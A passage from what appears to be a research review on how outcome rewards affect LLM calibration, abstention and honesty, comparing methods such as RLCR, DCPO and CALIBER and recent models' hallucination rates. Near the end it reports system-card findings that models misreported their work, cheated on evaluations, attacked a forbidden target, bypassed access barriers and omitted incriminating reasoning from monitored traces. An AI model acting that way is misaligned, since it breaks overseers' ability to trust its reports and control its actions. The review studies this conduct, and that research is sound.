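Qwen3 could have provided another such test, because the same weights can answer with or without extended reasoning. However, the results listed for its reasoning mode may be a copying error, because they are all identical to those for a different model, QwQ. The listed ECE on TriviaQA is 0.207 without reasoning and 0.063 with it.

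The study can't show that outcome rewards improve calibration, because it doesn't compare the same model immediately before and after training with them. The ordinary versions were instruction-tuned, so earlier post-training may already have damaged their calibration. Some of the reasoning models, like the one built on Qwen2.5, learned by imitation rather than from outcome rewards.

Whether the researchers asked about confidence may also matter. Yoon and colleagues told the models to assess their answers, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues mostly tested whether models would abstain unprompted. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset. So with extra reasoning, a model may state its confidence more accurately when asked without becoming more likely to abstain.

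## Can the damage be undone by changing the reward?

A poorly calibrated model may have lost information about which of its answers are likely wrong, or it may still have that information but report it badly. Bad reporting should be much easier to fix, either by rescaling the model's confidence or by rewarding the model for stating it honestly. Changing the reward is also the most direct test of the incentive hypothesis, because the model, the questions and the learning algorithm can stay the same.

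### Is the information lost or badly reported?

The simplest repair is a temperature correction, fitted on questions with known answers. It divides every logit by the same constant, so it adds no information about individual questions. If it works, the model's probabilities must already have distinguished easier questions from harder ones. The correction worked on Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. Plaut and colleagues' findings on chat models are consistent with this, since the models' probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right.

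*Beyond Binary Rewards* cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the confidence implied by their probabilities.

Outcome rewards can produce the opposite pattern. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Averaged over five test sets, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, while the probability it assigned to its whole response had an AUROC of 0.75.

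A model's stated confidence can leave out information because the model samples the digits. If "0.9" and "0.7" are both likely, it prints only one of them. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, averaged over the probabilities of the digits instead. For a GRPO-trained model on mathematics, the averages ranked the answers better, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86. They still didn't match the answers' accuracy, and ECE barely changed (0.199 to 0.192).

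In some models, information about whether an answer is correct is harder to extract. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model was trained on mathematics with an ordinary outcome reward. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, and the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.52. That probability is not very informative because the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning. A linear probe of the model's activations reached 0.65, and a separate 7B model trained to spot its errors reached 0.78. The separate model may have found errors by working on the problems itself, so the probe is better evidence that the original model still had the information. But on other subjects, the probe's AUROC was only 0.53.

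### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

RLCR, the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced, has the model answer a question and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score for the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

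p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence maximizes the reward whichever answer the model gives. With honest confidence, the reward is p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose again that answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Giving A with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for giving A with 100% confidence and 0.16 for giving B with 40% confidence.

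The method wouldn't work without the reward for correctness. With the Brier score alone, an honest 60% answer would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect 0. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer would still score better even with the correctness reward, because the honest 60% answer would average 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. This happens because log loss has no upper limit on its penalties. *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if they are bounded and correctness has enough weight.

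RLCR still gives little reward for progress on very hard problems. Raising the chance of success, p, from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward, p², by only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if correctness is given any weight above 1, greater accuracy always increases the reward, even when p is zero. With a weight of 2, the same improvement increases the reward by 0.0575.

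### RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning

The researchers first trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without SFT. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Another set used 15,000 mathematics problems. The ordinary reward depended only on correctness, and the researchers asked the models trained with it how confident they were at test time.

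| Training questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests | AUROC on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
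| Mathematics | Ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the kind of questions used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tests, models trained with RLCR had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of models trained with the ordinary reward, but it was still high.

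The ordinary reward also lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 93% in the base model to 100%. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement, although RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a confidence. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip this analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. When they had the ordinary model write one, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

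The base model's stated confidence was already poor, with an AUROC of 0.54, as one would expect after next-token prediction alone, so these runs don't show RLCR restoring a lost ability. RLCR taught the model something that neither pretraining nor the ordinary reward had.

### Two rewards from the same starting point

A stronger test of the incentive hypothesis needs a starting model whose confidence is at least somewhat informative. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *CALIBER*. They taught a 7B and a 30B model to state confidence in a fixed format, then trained copies of each on 30,000 mathematics problems, using the same algorithm with different rewards. They tested the trained models on new mathematics problems, TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

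| Model and test | ECE at start | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC at start | AUROC, ordinary reward | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.753 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.763 | 0.674 | 0.814 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.584 | 0.503 | 0.601 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.609 | 0.528 | 0.807 |
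| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.597 | 0.509 | 0.808 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.626 | 0.503 | 0.618 |

The ordinary reward worsened both measures in every row, although the 7B model's ECE on mathematics barely changed. RLCR improved both measures in every row except the last, where AUROC was almost unchanged. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was about 5%, the ordinary reward again raised ECE, but AUROC rose slightly in the 7B model and fell in the 30B one.

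This comparison includes the control needed to test the incentive hypothesis. The models' confidence was more informative before training with the ordinary reward than after it, and training with a different reward prevented this loss. The mathematics figures are somewhat inflated because Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they tested on. They didn't use TriviaQA or GPQA for that choice.

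The ordinary reward may do this damage because it reinforces everything in a successful response, including the stated confidence. If right answers come with high confidence numbers slightly more often than wrong ones, each update makes high numbers more common, until the model attaches them to nearly every answer.

The results also count against the strong form of the lag hypothesis, at least for confidence in checkable answers. Once the reward covered both accuracy and calibration, models of a fixed size improved at both. But RLCR's success can't show that the original reward was the only cause of poor calibration. The Qwen2.5 base model's stated confidence was already far too high before any training with rewards, and RLCR improved that too.

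RLCR can also help after ordinary post-training. Ma and colleagues applied it to the released Qwen3-8B, and the average ECE of the model's stated confidence across their mathematics tests fell from 0.435 to 0.139. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.5%, which can't explain the whole improvement. Accuracy plus ECE fell from about 90% to 70%, so the model also became much less confident.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

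Ma and colleagues argue that methods like RLCR face a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Their Proposition 4.2 concerns an overconfident model that tends to be more confident when it is right. Suppose half its responses to a question are right, and it states 90% confidence in the right ones and 70% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%, but its accuracy is only 50%. Making the 90% responses rarer would lower its average confidence, but it would also lower its accuracy, because those are the right responses. So an update that improves calibration in this way partly undoes an update that improves accuracy.

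The proposition doesn't establish a conflict in RLCR's reward. It compares average confidence with average accuracy and treats accuracy as a fixed target, without accounting for how a more accurate model would be less overconfident. RLCR instead scores each response separately. In the example, a right response earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.49. No stated confidence can bring a right response below 0 or a wrong one above it.

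RLCR could still slow learning. At 10% confidence, a right response earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01, a gap of 0.20 compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores the full gap if all responses state the same confidence. When they don't, the rewards also vary with stated confidence, which can make differences in correctness count for less.

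Changing the reward usually lowers measured accuracy only slightly. Ma and colleagues report an average accuracy of 56.5% for RLCR and 60.4% for GRPO. But the GRPO figure was only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so most of the gap seems to come from that requirement. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds and found that RLCR lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on mathematics and 2.8 on programming.

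Finlay and colleagues found a much larger loss in one of their tests. The 30B model's accuracy on GPQA was 54.0% at the start and 59.9% after training with the ordinary reward, but 42.8% after RLCR. The 7B model showed no such drop, and the other calibration methods in the comparison kept the 30B model's accuracy above 55%. An average over several tests could easily hide a failure like this.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, trains the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness, and the stated-confidence tokens only on a calibration reward. The target for the confidence combines whether the response was right with the share of the group's responses that were right. DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, averaging 60.8%, and had an ECE of 0.128.

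Fan and colleagues' repeat runs confirmed DCPO's advantage over RLCR in accuracy but not in calibration. On mathematics, DCPO got 72.2% right and RLCR 68.2%, but DCPO's ECE was 0.217 and RLCR's was 0.159. DCPO was also worse calibrated on programming.

DCPO's calibration reward may be partly responsible, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of the group's responses are right, the model can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to the response's correctness and the group's accuracy. The target is then 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. Stating 80% minimises the average absolute difference, so the reward favours overconfidence. With the same targets, a squared difference would favour stating 60%.

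### When abstention is an action

The error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks could also serve as training rewards. In theory, a model would then answer only when its confidence was above the threshold the penalty sets. Che and colleagues show that a model trained by gradual updates can instead end up refusing almost everything.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and a refusal scores 0, so answering beats refusing only above 82% confidence. The model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering scores an average of 0.45 on the easy half and −3.4 on the hard half, so the best policy is to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. But if the decision to answer depends partly on weights shared by all questions, the heavy losses on the hard half make the model refuse the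 easy questions too.

Once a model has almost stopped answering, it has trouble recovering. If P is the probability of answering, the reward changes the logit of P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. The effect of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model contains the same factor, so it also fades as P approaches zero and may not prevent the collapse. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

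Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions and having the model choose whether to answer or refuse with a separate first token. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten updates, then recovered after more than 6,000.

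They chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. The collapse requires this condition, which an ordinary training set may not meet. Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for both correctness and honestly reporting its confidence, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. On the same mixture, this made the 1.5B model more accurate and better calibrated, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that the model could have stated it in words.

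Training a model to abstain can still work. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put the required accuracy in the prompt and trained a single model to answer or abstain accordingly. An earlier method with the same aim produced a model that ignored the requirement. They trace this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight responses are wrong and six are refusals, the wrong ones have an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore can't learn from such a group that errors matter more when the requirement is stricter. Che and colleagues found a related effect in which, when answers are rare, the division turns every penalty into a penalty of 1 and so moves the threshold for answering to 50%.

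He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required. Their training may have avoided a collapse because many prompts set a low requirement, under which answering usually earned more reward than abstaining.

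### Confidence that comes in round numbers

A model can be well calibrated on average and still use so few confidence values that a user can't choose a useful threshold. In Fan et al.'s mathematics tests, the RLCR model's stated confidence allowed only 15 thresholds. On programming tests, the DCPO model allowed ten, and about half its answers shared the highest value. He et al. also found that their RLCR model always stated confidence to one decimal place, although the prompt didn't require this.

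Random variation in the stated number worsens a model's Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 50% half the time and 70% the other half scores 0.01 worse on average than one that always states 60%. Training on the Brier score therefore encourages the model to settle on one number for each answer. This doesn't explain why different answers get the same number. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B already used few values before their training began, so the new rewards didn't create this pattern, though they failed to remove it.

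Their alternative, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and computes the confidence from their relative probability instead of sampling a number. This value can vary continuously, and the researchers can train it directly with a squared-error loss instead of through a reward. It allowed 372 thresholds on mathematics. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% were right, compared with 91.0% for RLCR. CREDO was also more accurate overall, so better confidence estimates explain only part of that difference.

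### What each repair needs

Finlay and colleagues' own method, CALIBER, asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and this estimate is trained to match its success rate over a group of attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. The second estimate had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics in the 7B model, against 0.092 for RLCR. In the 30B model the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.029. Another method, which asked for confidence only before reasoning, reached 0.023 in the 30B model, but its AUROC was 0.51 because the model had learned its average accuracy and little about individual questions.

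| Method | What it needs | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature correction | One constant, fitted on questions with known answers | Adds no information about individual questions |
| Separate classifier | A second model trained on the first one's answers | Two models to run, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.33 on unfamiliar tests |
| RLCR | Checkable answers and a Brier score in the reward | 249 tokens per HotpotQA response instead of 92, and sometimes lower accuracy |
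| DCPO | Separate rewards for answer and confidence tokens | Worse calibrated than RLCR in Fan and colleagues' runs |
| CALIBER | Two confidence statements per response | 100 to 400 of the 500 training steps go to a warm-up on the first statement |
| CREDO | Two reserved tokens and access to their probabilities | The confidence isn't part of the written response |
| He and colleagues' method | A required accuracy in every prompt | Gives no confidence figure for individual answers |

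Skipping the extra written analysis in RLCR's responses shortened them to an average of 113 tokens on HotpotQA and kept most of the gain in calibration.

### How far the repair reaches

Training on mathematics taught Finlay and colleagues' models little about which obscure facts they didn't know. After RLCR, their 30B model had an expected calibration error of 0.44 on SimpleQA, although this was much better than the 0.94 it had with the ordinary reward. A 30B model that He and colleagues trained on both mathematics and HotpotQA fell short of the required accuracy on a version of SimpleQA by an average of 37 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that, on unfamiliar tests, RLCR models often assigned incompatible answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

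All the reward-based methods need a way to check answers during training. When answers can be checked, reinforcement learning doesn't have to result in poor calibration. Other questions need a different source of feedback.

The repair also covers only the behaviour that the reward scores. RLCR doesn't penalise a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, so a model could state 30% confidence and still argue as convincingly as before. It doesn't test whether the model keeps a right answer when a user objects, either. De Marez and colleagues' concern applies here, since a model that becomes less sure of its answers may give them up more easily. To reward a model for resisting false objections, training would have to include them.

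## Is judgment keeping pace with capability in the newest deployed models?

Most of the controlled experiments on rewards used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The commercial models that most people use are more capable, but outsiders can't retrain them with a different reward or test them after each stage of training. They can only test the finished models, which may show whether judgment has improved along with capability but can't show why.

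The set of newest models also changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November 2026, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by 13 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests run by the company Artificial Analysis.

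Results on judgment are scarcer. Anthropic's figures, which TecAdmin reproduces, show that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. That score doesn't show whether the model was unsure about the questions it got wrong. A calibration error would, but calculating it requires the model's confidence in each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of the public evidence on frontier models therefore concerns factual errors and willingness to decline.

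### Knowing more or guessing less?

Artificial Analysis has run one test of this kind on successive models for about a year. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer does not lower the score. This amounts to the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, set at 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

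The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get fully right. If a is the share of questions the model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, the net score is

100 × [a − h(1 − a)].

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so it must have got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but given its net score it must have got about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76%.

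Differences in general capability don't explain gaps this large. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Carbon only narrowly beat Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. Opus got 66% of the AA-Omniscience questions right in its Xhigh setting. If it was about as accurate in the Max setting, where it scored 48, its hallucination rate there was around 50%, more than four times Carbon's.

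A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining often, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. The headline of Martindale's article calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, at 4%. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

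Even so, the best models have improved a great deal. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%. If its accuracy was similar at launch, it answered over 40% of the questions wrong, compared with about 5% for Carbon a year later. An easier test can't explain the improvement, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Most of the improvement seems to come from fewer wrong guesses rather than more knowledge.

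Not every developer made this progress at the same time. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) quotes hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test in April but still often guessed when it didn't know the answer. The post attributes high rates to model size, but these models come from four developers and differ in many other ways. We also can't compare Fable 5's rate with the 69% for Fable 5.1, because the questions changed in between and the settings may have too.

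Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the test's public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should be higher, so memorised answers probably don't explain the high scores. A developer could still have trained a model to decline obscure questions, which would raise scores on both sets.

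### What the developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason.

This way of choosing conversations favours a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of all questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the test consists only of the old model's errors, the old model might fail nearly every question and the new one about 10%, even though they are equally accurate overall. The bias would be smaller if most of the reported errors came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

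OpenAI also tested whether the models misreported their own work. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims, such as reporting a check it hadn't run, four times as often as Astra. In tasks that would normally require a search, but where the search tool was unavailable, Sol's final message omitted that fact ten times as often as Astra's. Both comparisons used the maximum reasoning effort and left out the standard instructions OpenAI uses in its own products to prevent such behaviour.

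Anthropic reports a similar improvement in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, with hallucination and sycophancy "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was still less aligned overall than Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's alignment assessment also covers misuse and risky actions, so the same ordering may not hold for judgment. If it does, it counts against the strong form of the lag hypothesis.

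A recent ChatGPT update shows why a single trend line can mislead. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna that free users had received three weeks earlier with one meant to give shorter answers with less flattery. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 after an adjustment for length, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version.

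OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users, so the reduction in sycophancy is only a stated aim. If sycophancy did fall, one part of judgment improved while another got worse within three weeks. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users, so it is understandable that a developer would accept some decline elsewhere to reduce flattery.

### Comparisons across many models

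In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared many models and found that the relationship between judgment and capability depended on the measure. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA but worse at resisting sycophancy. One reason is that TruthfulQA partly tests knowledge, so a model that knows more facts will give more true answers even if it is no more honest.

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it takes to be true, then give it a reason to say something else. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answers, whether or not those were correct. A model that consistently says Sydney is the capital of Australia is therefore honest but inaccurate. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

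According to a third-party summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 system card suggests a similar split among Claude models. The share of correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, rose from about 46% to 70.2%. Honesty on MASK stayed at 95.4%, which left little room to rise, and honesty about questions with false premises rose only from 76% to 80%. False premises are the better comparison. The failure rate on those questions fell by a sixth, while the share of factual questions without a correct answer fell by almost half. That fits the weak form of the lag hypothesis, although percentages from two tests don't share a common scale.

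In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues compared newer models with their predecessors. Their composite score weights declining or hedging at 30%, avoiding unqualified false answers at 45%, and calibration on unqualified answers at 25%. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs, by an average of 0.052.

| Older → newer model | Change in composite | Declined or hedged | Accuracy of unqualified answers | ECE of unqualified answers |
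|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | +0.026 | 85.9% → 86.1% | 21% → 20% | 0.52 → 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | +0.023 | 82.2% → 73.7% | 29% → 39% | 0.40 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +0.067 | 36.5% → 42.5% | 12% → 15% | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | +0.093 | 27.5% → 28.0% | 10% → 12% | 0.70 → 0.37 |

Better calibration accounts for about 0.047 of the average gain of 0.052. Restraint hardly changed in two of the four pairs, rose in one and fell in the other. Since nearly all the questions were meant to be beyond the models' knowledge, GPT-5.4-mini should have declined far more than 28% of them.

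Calibration improved mainly because the newer model stated less confidence. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell from about 79% in GPT-4o mini to 49% in GPT-5.4-mini, while accuracy rose by only two or three points. In Shen's small chat models, by contrast, ECE fell because confidence stayed high and accuracy rose towards it. A newer model can evidently learn to state less confidence without learning to decline, which looks like progress in monitoring without much progress in control.

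The evidence for a general trend is weak, though. If newer models were equally likely to be better or worse, all four differences would be in the same direction one time in eight. Half the questions were about invented entities or missing values, where no unqualified answer could be correct. On those, lower confidence always improves calibration, even if the model can't tell which questions it can answer. When Şenol and colleagues gave each type of question equal weight in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first to fourth on the composite.

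Their automatic labels also understated restraint by about 14 percentage points in a human-checked sample, and the error was smaller for Claude models than for others. This difference could exaggerate Claude's lead over other families, but it matters less when comparing a model with its predecessor. The four Claude models still took the top four places with human labels.

The study doesn't show whether more capable models are more honest. Its only capability test had 259 questions whose answers were in a supplied document, and the models got 99.2% of them right. GPT-5.4-mini made no errors on it but came twelfth of fourteen on the composite. Inability to read the documents therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but scores on a harder test might still correlate with honesty. The study also excluded any model whose reasoning couldn't be switched off, which removed two newer Gemini models.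 It dropped GPT-5.5 because the model didn't respond reliably enough.

### When the measure of capability depends on cheating

These comparisons assume that researchers can measure capability separately from judgment. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

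Counting a successful cheat as a success overstates what the model can do legitimately, but counting it as a failure may understate this, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it couldn't cheat. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, so the estimate is hardly a measure of capability alone.

Cheating resembles the effect of outcome rewards on confidence, though it isn't one of the four dispositions that make up judgment here. If a check on the final result can't detect cheating, a reward based on that check is the same for a cheat as for an honest solution. METR's estimate doesn't show that such rewards caused the cheating, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained without them for comparison.

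OpenAI's tests suggest that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and added a second target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, to the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI says that it didn't train Astra on similar traps, but that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during training. The effect of that penalty may have carried over to these exercises, although Astra also differs from Sol in many other ways.

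OpenAI built another test after Astra's training had finished. In it, a model doing office work met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have been trained on this test, so the result is better evidence of a general improvement than one from a test OpenAI had used throughout development. A model may still behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges.

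OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work is harder to interpret. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but the flags were based on each model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour that went undetected.

### Which patterns could separate the hypotheses?

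Results for deployed models can't show which part of training caused an improvement. OpenAI describes changes to Astra's training that range from the mix of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Size, data and rewards may all have changed together, and developers mostly don't release the base versions of these models, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model makes more or fewer errors than its base version did.

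Developers who know that a test penalises guessing can train models to do better on it by rewarding them for declining to answer similar questions. If the models then improved, that would be evidence that rewards affect judgment, in line with the incentive hypothesis. But it wouldn't show that rewards had caused the earlier guessing, and the improvement might not extend to other kinds of question.

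The lag hypothesis would gain support if judgment trailed capability in every developer's models, despite their different training methods, and if the gap grew with each generation. AA-Omniscience doesn't show this so far. The best net score has risen quickly, and models with similar capability have very different hallucination rates. A better test would measure discrimination, which is a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If accuracy kept rising without an improvement in discrimination, lower hallucination rates would only mean that developers had moved the threshold for answering.

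Comparing models of different sizes that were trained the same way would help isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that these cheaper models were trained with methods similar to Astra's and share its advances in factuality and alignment. If independent tests found that all three had about the same judgment despite large differences in capability, that would suggest that the training method affects judgment more than scale does. It wouldn't separate the effect of rewards from that of demonstrations, because the method includes both.

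The two versions of GPT-6 Luna are closer to a comparison at fixed size, assuming OpenAI updated the same underlying model. A change in factual errors within three weeks is hard to attribute to scale. The result would favour the incentive hypothesis if OpenAI had changed only a reward, or the imitation hypothesis if it had changed only the example responses. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds before a conversation) could also have made the answers shorter and less flattering without further training.

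## Does the argument carry over from calibration to wisdom?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from questions with known answers, such as trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice tests. But many decisions that call for good judgment, such as whether a family should sell its business or how a government should respond to a threat, may have no answer that everyone would accept, even years later. Some writers nonetheless see overconfidence and sycophancy as signs of a broader problem, in which AI systems become more intelligent without becoming wiser.

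### What wisdom involves

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines wisdom as a set of abilities for dealing with intractable problems, which analytic methods such as optimisation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, or because the choice will change what the person choosing wants. In other cases, nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, the underlying process keeps changing, or the situation is unlike anything seen before. Finding the best answer may also take more computation than anyone has.

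On this account, people handle such problems with two kinds of strategy, object-level and metacognitive. They use object-level strategies to work out possible actions. These include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation arose and might develop, and formal tools such as risk scores. Object-level strategies often conflict, so people also need metacognition (thinking about their own thinking) to gather the information a strategy requires, choose between strategies and check that the result makes sense.

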